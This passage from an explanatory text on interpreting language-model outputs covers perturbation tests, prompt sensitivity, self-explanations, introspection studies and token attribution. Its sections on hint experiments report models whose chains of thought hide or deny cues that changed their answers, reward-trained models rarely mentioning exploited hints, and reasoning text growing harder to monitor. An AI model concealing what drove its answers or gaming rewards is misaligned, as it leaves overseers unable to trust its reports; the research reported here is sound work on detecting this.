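Sometimes nobody knows in advance which property a change to the prompt will affect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test for that case, which they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. It asks whether the outputs changed in meaning at all:

1. Sample k outputs from the original prompt and k from the changed one. A separate model turns each output into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning.
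2. Compute the similarity of every pair of outputs from the original prompt, and of every pair with one output from each prompt. With k at 10, that makes 45 and 100 similarities.
3. Measure how far apart these two collections are. The paper uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This number is the effect size.
4. Shuffle the 2k outputs into two random groups and recompute the effect size. Do this B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an effect at least as large) / (1 + B).

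If the change had no effect, it wouldn't matter which prompt an output came from, so the real grouping should look like a random shuffle. The test shuffles outputs rather than similarities, because similarities that share an output are not independent. Shuffling requires no further runs of the model, but with B shuffles the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(1 + B). Each of ten tests at the corrected level of 0.005 therefore needs at least 199 shuffles.

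In their main demonstration, Rauba and colleagues put a role instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a medical question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four others, including a comedian and a child, to change them. On GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, and the other roles had one in five of eight tests. They conclude that these larger models respond more sensibly than the smaller ones they tested, which showed no such pattern.

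This conclusion depends heavily on the embedding model. The appendix repeats the test with three other embedding models, and with each, all eight roles have a significant effect, including doctor and nurse. The comedian and the child still have the largest effects, so the ranking of roles is more trustworthy than the result on whether any single role has a significant effect. In prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, no role has a significant effect, which could mean that the role has lost its influence or that the test has become too weak to detect it.

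A significant result also doesn't show what changed. Someone interested in right-leaning articles would do better to classify the outputs and compare the shares that lean right, as in the Fisher test above. Goethals and colleagues cite an earlier version of Rauba's test, but their algorithm uses only the threshold to decide whether to accept an explanation.

### What to put in place of a word

Even a difference that chance cannot explain may have little to do with the word's meaning. OLMo's score fell from 8 to 1 when underscores replaced "to" in the RFK headline. If the true rate had stayed at 0.8, a score that low would occur about four times in a million, but "to" has no political leaning. Both models are base models, trained to continue text rather than follow instructions, so a row of underscores in a headline may lead them to write a quiz instead of a news story.

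One could check this easily by adding underscores where they replace no word, such as after the headline. If the score still falls, the mask is responsible rather than the missing word. Goethals and colleagues report that special masking tokens gave results comparable to underscores, but that compares one kind of mask with another.

Each kind of replacement also tests something different. Deleting "old" from "Write a short story about an old sailor" tests what the model would write if the prompt had never mentioned age, but it leaves the ungrammatical "an sailor". Masking gives "an ____ sailor", from which the model can infer that a word is missing and that it probably starts with a vowel. Replacing "old" with "elderly" keeps the meaning and tests the choice of word. If the stories stay just as sad, the sadness probably depends on the sailor's age rather than on the word "old".

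Results on test questions suggest that damaged text can itself change how a model answers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. It reports the average drop in accuracy under the most harmful change of each kind. Changes to words, such as typos, splits and extra spaces, lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better at its usual settings.

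A mask is more like a damaged word than a paraphrase, though none of these edits was a mask. A language model wrote the paraphrases in Brittlebench, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. The study also ran each version of a question only once, so it cannot fully separate the effect of wording from random variation.

### Sensitive models and faulty classifiers

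Prompt sensitivity means that a model's output changes considerably when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), for example, cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model. An explanation based on one wording of a request may therefore not apply to another.

How serious this is depends on the kind of change to the prompt and the kind of question. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, gave four families of open models questions with fixed answers and questions about opinions or values. They switched sampling off, so any change in the answer came from the prompt. When words were replaced with synonyms, an average of about 94% of a question's variants gave the most common answer, for both kinds of question. Changes in format, such as spacing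 and capital letters, lowered this to 87% for questions with fixed answers and 74% for questions about opinions. An explanation of a model's political leaning is therefore probably more fragile than an explanation of its answer to a factual question.

Kamal and colleagues found by far the lowest consistency when they reordered the answer options, a surprisingly low 49% for fixed answers and 33% for opinions. They report translating substituted labels back to the original options, but it is less clear whether they did the same for reordered ones. If they compared only the letters, a model that always chose the right answer would count as inconsistent whenever that answer moved, for example from A to C.

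Scoring errors of this sort can account for much of the apparent sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve templates, which were different wordings and layouts of the same task. On one science test, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 when software scored the probabilities of the answer options. It fell to 0.005 when another language model judged whether the written answers were correct. Some real sensitivity remained. When human annotators checked a sample of answers, correctness still differed between templates for 27% of the questions.

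The classifier in a prompt-counterfactual explanation can fail in the same way. Suppose it detects 90% of right-leaning articles and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If masking a word lowers the true share of right-leaning articles from 0.8 to 0.4, the measured share falls from 0.74 to 0.42, so the effect looks smaller than it is but has the right direction.

Now suppose that masking leaves the true share at 0.8, but makes the articles so odd that the classifier detects only half of the right-leaning ones. The measured share is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, which is again 0.42. We therefore can't use the scores alone to determine whether masking changed the articles' political leaning or made the classifier worse at detecting it. More samples don't help, because they don't change the classifier's error rates. Someone has to read some of the outputs from both prompts and label them without knowing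 which prompt they came from.

### Prompting as an experiment

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) distinguishes prompt engineering from prompt science. In prompt engineering, people look for a prompt that works well, often without asking why it works. In prompt science, they vary prompts systematically to test a falsifiable claim, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy in mathematics. The paper argues that researchers who regard prompting as a collection of tricks, because of its many pitfalls, confuse the two. On this view, changing a prompt is as much a causal intervention as switching off part of a network, but at a different level of the system.

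Shift ciphers replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues found that language models handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, much better than other shifts. A model that had learned the general rule should have managed a shift of 8 about as well. The result therefore suggests, without anyone having to look inside the model, that the ability came at least partly from seeing the common shifts in training.

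Holtzman and Tan also answer the complaint that prompts are brittle, arguing that if a comma changes the output, the experimenter has learned that commas influence the model. That is fair when the experimenter is studying the comma's effect, but less helpful when the aim was to measure something else. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which examines psychological research on language models, cites a study in which trivial changes to a prompt altered the models' answers more than 70% of the time. A personality score from one such prompt is weak evidence about the model. Experimenters should therefore repeat the comparison across several wordings and claim only what holds in most of them.

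A more basic objection is that these experiments show what triggers a behaviour but not how the model produces it. Holtzman and Tan partly accept this. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: what a system does and why, what procedure it follows, and how its parts carry out that procedure. They say prompting is strongest on the first level, research on a model's internals is strongest on the third, and both contribute to the second.

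Researchers trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and found that different networks had learned different procedures. If two such networks both answer every question correctly, counting their answers cannot show that they use different procedures.

How much this matters depends on who is asking. A loan applicant may need to know only that what their letter said depended mainly on their short employment record. An engineer who wants to predict what the model will do on untested prompts has more reason to ask about the mechanism, because two procedures that agree on every tested prompt can differ on a new one.

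## Asking the model to explain its own output

The loan applicant and the engineer could also skip the experiments and ask the model why it wrote what it did, which takes one more run instead of hundreds. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar give this saving in computation as one reason to study such answers. Researchers call the answer a self-explanation. The model produces it the same way it produces any other text, so its fluency is not evidence that it is true.

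A user can ask a model for the reasons behind its answer, the input words that mattered, or the smallest edit to the input that would have changed the answer. Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before answering.

| What the model writes | When it is faithful | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, such as a short employment record | The stated factor affected the output, and no omitted factor mattered more | Change the factor, sample many outputs and compare the shares |
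| A list of the words that mattered | Changing these words affects the output more than changing others | Replace the listed words, then the same number of other words |
| The smallest edit that would change the answer | The edit changes the answer and no smaller edit does | Run the edited prompt in a new conversation, then search for smaller edits |
| A chain of thought | The answer depends on the written steps, and they omit no important influence | Alter the steps, or add a cue to the prompt and see whether the steps mention it |

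The first three come after the answer, so they cannot have caused it. A chain of thought is part of the model's input when it writes the answer, so it can affect what the model writes. But the answer might have been the same without it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, cites evidence that asking for reasons in the original prompt can make a model's answers less accurate, so it is safer to ask afterwards. The paper also warns against judging faithfulness from a single run. For example, if a longer employment record lowers the chance of refusal from 70% to 40%, a single run with the longer record may still end in refusal and wrongly suggest that the record didn't matter.

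### The smallest edit that would change the answer

This kind of self-explanation is the easiest to check. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses three prediction tasks small enough to find the correct edit by brute force. In one, a model predicts from a person's age and education level whether they earn more than $50,000. The researchers ran the model on all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 education levels, so they knew, for each person, the most similar person who would get the opposite prediction. They then asked the model for an edit that would reverse its prediction and tested that edit in a new conversation.

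The seven models in the study usually gave edits that changed the prediction as intended but were much larger than necessary. The study measures an edit's size by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging over the features. OpenAI's o3 reversed its prediction every time, but on a heart disease task its edits overshot the nearest successful one by 0.50 on average, half the greatest possible distance. When it had to edit a house so that the predicted price exceeded $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Such an edit is correct, but we learn almost nothing from it about where the model's prediction changes.

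When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models made edits that were too small. On the income task, the average share of edits that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the answer matched a smallest successful edit 15% of the time, up from 3% without the instruction. For a loan applicant, an edit that is too small is probably worse than one that is larger than necessary, because someone told that two more years of employment would have brought approval may wait two years and be refused again.

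Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Arithmetic wasn't the problem, at least for o3, which picked the nearest of four candidates every time in a separate test. Unstable predictions don't explain the failures either, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The researchers also read 30 chains of thought by a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no attempt to predict its own answers. It often wrote about the decision as if another model were making it. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised the share of successful edits only from 21% to 23%.

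Software can test a proposed edit before anyone relies on it, which catches edits that fail. Finding out whether a smaller edit would work still requires a search like the one in the previous section.

### The hint experiment

An experimenter can add an influence to a prompt and check whether it appears in the chain of thought, even though nobody can list every influence on that reasoning. The idea comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. In one version, described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was the first option. The models then chose the first option more often, but their reasoning supported it on other grounds and did not mention the pattern.

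The usual form of the experiment today has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the cue.
4. Count how often the chain of thought in these cases acknowledges the cue.

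*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), applied this to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose parameters are public. The models answered 498 questions, and the five hints that added text changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was now 75%. To explain the difference from Chen's result, Young suggests that his own hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that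 he used a looser criterion for acknowledgment.

Young's own data show that the criterion matters a great deal. He graded every case by two methods. In the first method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, software searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only the cases without a match to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
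|---|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |

The professor has the highest acknowledgment rate by phrase search but the second-lowest by the judge, probably because the reasoning usually mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgment, but a judge who asks whether the reasoning depended on the professor may not. A model's faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the grading rule.

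The low rates for the last hint may partly be due to chance, because that hint changed the answer in only 11% of runs. If adding any irrelevant sentence changed the answer in 6% of runs, and a third of those changes happened to land on the hinted option, chance would account for about 120 of the 650 cases. In those cases, the hint's content would not have influenced the answer, so there would be no influence for the reasoning to mention. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how many such cases there are.

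Young also searched for hint-related keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. On average, they appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, although a short answer that leaves out most of the reasoning would produce the same gap. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn of the hint.

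*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with identical cues, placed either in the user's message or in text that a software tool returned. The location affected how faithful the reasoning was, and more reasoning effort did not close the gap for GPT-OSS. This matters for agents because much of their input comes from tools.

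A model can also deny that something influenced its answer, which is worse than leaving it out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, although the hints had changed their answers.

### When the reasoning leaves out a cause

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is right if faithful means that the written steps helped to produce the answer. A hint might lead the model to consider option C first, and the model might then choose C because of a mistaken argument in its written steps. The written reasoning would be incomplete, but correcting the mistake could still change the answer.

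To find out whether the steps matter, one has to change them. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text. If the answer stays the same after such changes, it probably didn't depend on what the text said. They found that the dependence varied greatly from task to task. (Finer tests resample single steps.)

Task difficulty seems to be an important reason for the variation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning, measures their effect on what follows, and concludes that the role of the reasoning depends on how hard the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task well, and another in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

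A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how the model did a long calculation than of how it reached a judgement it could have made without writing anything down. Refusing a loan is probably such a judgement.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. One way to find it is to ask two opposite questions, such as whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine and whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. If a model answers yes to both and gives a different argument each time, at least one of the arguments is suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies on standard test questions. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not always faithful.

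Newer models are not necessarily easier to check this way. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning text of its model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than before.

### Using an explanation to predict other answers

The hint experiment counts failures. One can also ask how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models:

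1. A model reads a description of, for example, a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its prediction.
2. The researchers pick a similar patient from the same dataset, who differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first patient and the first model's answer, and guesses what the first model will say about the second patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
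4. The researchers run the first model on the second patient and check both guesses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 30%.

All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. Randomness in the models' answers limits the maximum score but doesn't explain most of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have scored 78%, compared with 36% for the actual predictors.

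This result is compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation that leaves out the professor's opinion may still correctly report that the model weighs chest pain heavily, and knowing this helps predict the model's answer about the next patient.

The same study found explanations that were convincing but false. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that its principle was not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Across models, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The average score was 6% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on a diabetes task.

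To test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each of its explanations with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers see this as evidence of self-knowledge. However, the other models' explanations scored 88% to 95% as high, so most of the benefit seems to come from general reasoning about the case, which any good model can supply.

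Each of these tasks had two possible answers. The study leaves open how to score explanations of free text, such as the story about the sailor.

### Training models to explain themselves

If untrained self-explanations are unreliable, one can measure what influenced the output and train the model to give explanations that match. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) did this with attribution scores in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They scored how much each word of the prompt contributed to the log probability of the answer and, separately, to that of the explanation, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

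The average correlation for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of commonsense questions was 0.18 with LIME as the attribution method. The researchers sampled five explanations for each answer and used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the one with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest. The average rose to 0.21. Training the model only to imitate the best explanations lowered it to 0.11.

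The improvement also depended on the attribution method. Models trained with LIME improved little when scored with a gradient-based method, and vice versa. When both methods ranked the same explanations in another test, they agreed on the best one about 20% of the time, and agreement among the top three was about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but if there were five explanations for each answer, as in the rest of the study, two random rankings would agree just as often. So it is hard to say whether the training made explanations match the causes of the answer or just one way of measuring them.

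The scores also don't reflect what the explanation claims. If debt determined the answer, the explanation "the applicant's debt played no part" could still score well, because the word "debt" in the prompt contributes heavily to that sentence.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They removed the hint and recorded the model's new answer, which was different in about half of the cases. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

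| Model that predicts the effect of the hint on Qwen3-8B | Both facts correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the task | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 83.4% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. Training corrected most of this failure, which shows that models can sometimes be trained to report the influence of a hint. But the experiment tested only one kind of hint, in a model that answers immediately without a chain of thought, so it is weak evidence about subtler influences, such as a professor's opinion or the wording of a headline.

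Li and colleagues attribute the advantage over Llama to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own internals that other models lack. They found the same pattern when they trained models to predict the effects of changing activations and to describe activations in words, a task related to what verbalizers do. The hint results may also have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen has low confidence on the same questions as Qwen, so it can predict which answers a hint is likely to change without using any record of how Qwen reached the original answer. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the trained copy is, strictly speaking, a different model from the one it explains.

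### Whether models can introspect

In this research, introspection means that a model knows something about its own states that an outside observer of its behaviour does not. It does not imply consciousness. Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), propose a modest definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. If a model correctly describes itself as a neural network because its training data included that fact, the report is not introspective under this definition.

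Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain. Without this training, most models did worse than always guessing the most common behaviour.

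Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested models without any such training. They asked the models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than those of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

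These studies compare a model's reports with its behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead changed the internal states of Claude models and tested whether this affected their reports. He counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, is caused by the state it describes, and meets two further conditions. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output, and it must represent the state internally as its own before reporting it. He concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition.

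The main experiment works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for requests about other words. The result is a vector that stands for dust.
2. Tell the model that someone may inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector to the activations at one layer while the model responds.
4. Count a success only if the response is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identifies it correctly.

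Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one. The 20% comes from the best layer and strength Lindsey tried, so it somewhat overstates typical performance. Injecting the same vectors did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

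In another experiment, which is closer to explaining an output, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, "bread", as if the model had written it, and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he had also injected the vector for bread into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its account of its intention therefore depended partly on earlier activations and not just on the visible text. But its claim to have intended the word was false, because Lindsey had chosen it.

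Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a replication by Vogel in a version of Qwen. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect that something had happened without identifying what. Many of the wrong guesses were common, concrete words such as "apple", which was also among the words that one of Lindsey's model variants named most often without an injection.

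*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) concludes that reports in Lindsey's experiment reflect only that something is unusual, and that there is no evidence that models monitor their activations as such. The paper also criticises tests in which a model learns to predict labels derived from its activations, because one could often predict these labels from the input text alone. Without that shortcut, the models did little better than chance.

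Detecting that something is unusual would be of limited use to someone who wants to know why the sailor drowned. The reader needs the model to identify the cause, and the story may contain nothing that the model would detect as unusual. The open models often identified the wrong cause, even when the real one was a single word that researchers had added on purpose.

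## Dividing the probability of a response among the parts of a prompt

Anyone who runs a language model on their own hardware can read the probability it assigns to each token. They can therefore compute how much more probable a response is with a certain word in the prompt than without it, instead of estimating this from samples. The result depends on what replaces the word, as it also does when counting sampled outputs.

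### Averaging over the words that could have been there

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the response's probability given the full prompt with its average probability over all the tokens that could have stood in one position. The score for position i is

Aᵢ = log [ p(r | prompt) / Σ_w B(w) × p(r | prompt with w at position i) ]

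where r is the response and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. B(w) is the probability of w at that position given the rest of the prompt, and these weights add up to 1.

A language model doesn't supply B(w) directly, because B(w) depends on the tokens after the position as well as those before it. Bayes' rule solves this problem:

B(w) = p(w | before) × p(after | before, w) / Σ_v p(v | before) × p(after | before, v)

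"Before" and "after" are the parts of the prompt on either side of the position, and v also runs over the vocabulary. The first factor is a next-token probability. The second is the product of the next-token probabilities for the rest of the prompt, with w in place. One can therefore put each w in that position, append the original response, and read all the necessary probabilities from the model.

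Suppose the prompt is "In two words, end a story about an old sailor" and the response is "He drowned". To keep the sums short, suppose also that "sailor" has a negligible probability after every word except these three:

| Word | Probability after "an" | Probability that "sailor" follows | Product | Weight B | Probability of "He drowned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
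| English | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| injured | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The average probability of the response is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.016. The actual probability, 0.04, is 2.5 times as high, so "old" scores ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If the prompt had said "English" and the response had been the same, "English" would have scored ln(0.01/0.016), or about −0.47. A negative score means the word made the response less probable than average.

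Now suppose that deleting "old" lowers the response's probability to 0.01. The deletion score is ln 4, or about 1.39, which is about 50% higher than the score based on the average. The two scores differ here because the average includes "old" itself, with a weight of 0.2. Averaging over only the other two words would give a probability of 0.01, and therefore the same score of ln 4.

A more serious problem with including the word itself in the average is that a predictable word scores close to zero, however much it affects the response. If the rest of the prompt makes a word certain, its weight is 1, the average equals the actual probability, and the score is log 1 = 0. More generally, the score cannot exceed −log B, where B is the actual word's weight, so a word with a weight of 0.99 can score at most 0.01. Suppose the bank's prompt states the applicant's debt twice as £40,000. Each figure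 is almost certain given the other, so both score close to zero even if the debt decided the outcome.

Whether this is a fault depends on the explanation target. By Bayes' rule, the score equals the log of the factor by which the response raises the probability of the word. In the example, someone who knows the rest of the prompt gives "old" a probability of 0.2, and someone who has also read "He drowned" gives it 0.5. As a measure of how the response changes the word's probability, a score of zero is correct for a word that anyone could have filled in from the rest of the prompt, but it does not mean that the model ignored the word.

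The method also requires a lot of computation, since it scores the altered prompt once for every token in the vocabulary, at every position. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a prompt of 40 tokens requires about two million evaluations, and many newer models have larger vocabularies. Shilpika and colleagues computed the full sum on a supercomputer's GPUs. They suggest limiting it to the most probable tokens but leave this for future work. This could miss tokens with large weights if it ranks them by next-token probability alone. In the table, "English" is half as probable as "old" after "an", yet its weight is 2.5 times as large because "sailor" is more likely to follow it.

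### Results from eight small models

Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They used seven prompts adapted from standard benchmarks, including "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?" For each model and prompt, they analysed one response generated without sampling and the most frequent response from 500 runs with top-p sampling.

They also computed each token's contextual entropy, which measures how many alternatives the context leaves open:

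S = −Σ_w B(w) × log B(w)

The entropy is zero when only one token is possible and highest when all are equally probable. In the sailor example it is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three words. Taking the response into account changes the weights to 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19, but lowers the entropy only to 1.02. A response can therefore make one word much more probable while barely changing the entropy.

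Most tokens with scores near zero also had low entropy. This is partly arithmetic, because a word that the context makes nearly certain cannot have a high score. The exceptions were mainly in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, where many tokens had scores near zero but high entropy. The context did not predict these tokens, and the response did not depend on them. The paper calls them noise tokens and takes a large number of them as a sign that training had not converged on the distribution of the training texts.

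However, the same pattern occurred in a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One prompt began "The police officer walked into the room", and the model gave "customs" and "security" higher probabilities than "police" in that position. The response described the officer examining a doorknob. Taking the response into account hardly changed the probabilities of the candidate words, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0075 (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, *Explainable AI for Science*, slides). The kind of officer has little to do with what happens to the doorknob, so the low score seems sensible and is not evidence of poor training. A better test of the convergence claim would compare versions of one model saved at different stages of training, which the paper describes as future work.

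In the most useful example, a prompt labelled a text "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. Llama gave a muddled reply that began "1997?" Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, had divided the label into "Pass" and "age", and "age" had a negative score. The alternatives the model preferred included "entence", the end of "Sentence". Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a clearer reply, "The answer is 1997", and so did changing it to the nonsense word "Passentence". The researchers could therefore use the score to find a possible edit, then confirm it by running the model. The example also shows that the scores depend on how a tokenizer divides words, even though the user has no settings to choose.

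In a broader check, the researchers replaced each token with its most likely alternatives and generated new responses. Replacing tokens with scores far from zero, whether positive or negative, led to more varied responses and fewer exact copies of the original. This is encouraging because it tests the score on newly generated text, not only on the probabilities used to compute it.

The paper also compares the score with five other methods, including LIME, using four measures of faithfulness on six of the eight models. It reports that the score was better than the others or close to them in most cases. But these tests remove a word by replacing it with another, which may favour the score because it treats a word as absent in a similar way. The study used only seven prompts, which is enough to show that the score can be computed and often gives sensible results, but too few to show that it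 is better than other methods. The study also provides no evidence about large models or prompts of several pages.

### Cheaper ways to remove parts of a prompt

Four other methods avoid the sum over the vocabulary. Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite in 2024 to find the sentences in a supplied document that led to a response. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, and *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) presents gSMILE. Liang, Wu and colleagues published the newest method, DeltaTrace, in *DELTATRACE* in October 2026.

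| Method | What it removes in each run | What it measures | How it computes the scores | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | A random selection, on average half of the sentences | Log odds of the original response | Fits a linear model with few nonzero scores | Often about 32 |
| MExGen | A few sentences, phrases or words | Log probability of the original response, or similarity of the new response to it | Fits a linear model, or averages over neighbouring parts | A multiple of the number of parts, such as 10 |
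| gSMILE | A varying selection of words | Distance between the new response and the original | Fits a weighted linear model | 32 to 1,024 in the tests |
| DeltaTrace | All the chosen tokens at once | Log probability of the original response | Passes the total change back through the network | Two forward and one backward |

The scores can depend on how much of the prompt is removed in each run. Suppose two sentences in the bank's prompt both mention the applicant's short employment record, and the log probability of the refusal letter falls by 4 only when both are missing. Removing one sentence at a time leaves the log probability unchanged, so both sentences score zero. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each sentence, both are missing in about a quarter of the runs, and a linear model fitted to enough of these runs gives each a score of 2. The second result is more useful to an applicant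 who wants to know whether their employment record mattered. But it comes from prompts with about half their sentences missing, and the model may respond differently to those than to the full prompt.

ContextCite greatly reduces the number of runs the coin-toss method needs for a long document. It assumes that only a few sentences matter and adds a penalty to the linear fit that pushes most scores to exactly zero. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the sentences with the highest scores, the response's probability fell further than when they removed sentences chosen by simpler methods, such as similarity to the response. The procedure needs the model's probability for a given response, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text.

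MExGen can work with text alone by scoring how similar each new response is to the original. One option is BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using vectors from a language model. To save runs, MExGen starts with whole sentences and divides only the important ones further. With 20 sentences and ten runs per part, the first stage takes 200 runs. If the user then splits three sentences into four phrases each, the remaining 17 sentences and 12 phrases make 29 parts, and the second stage takes 290 runs.

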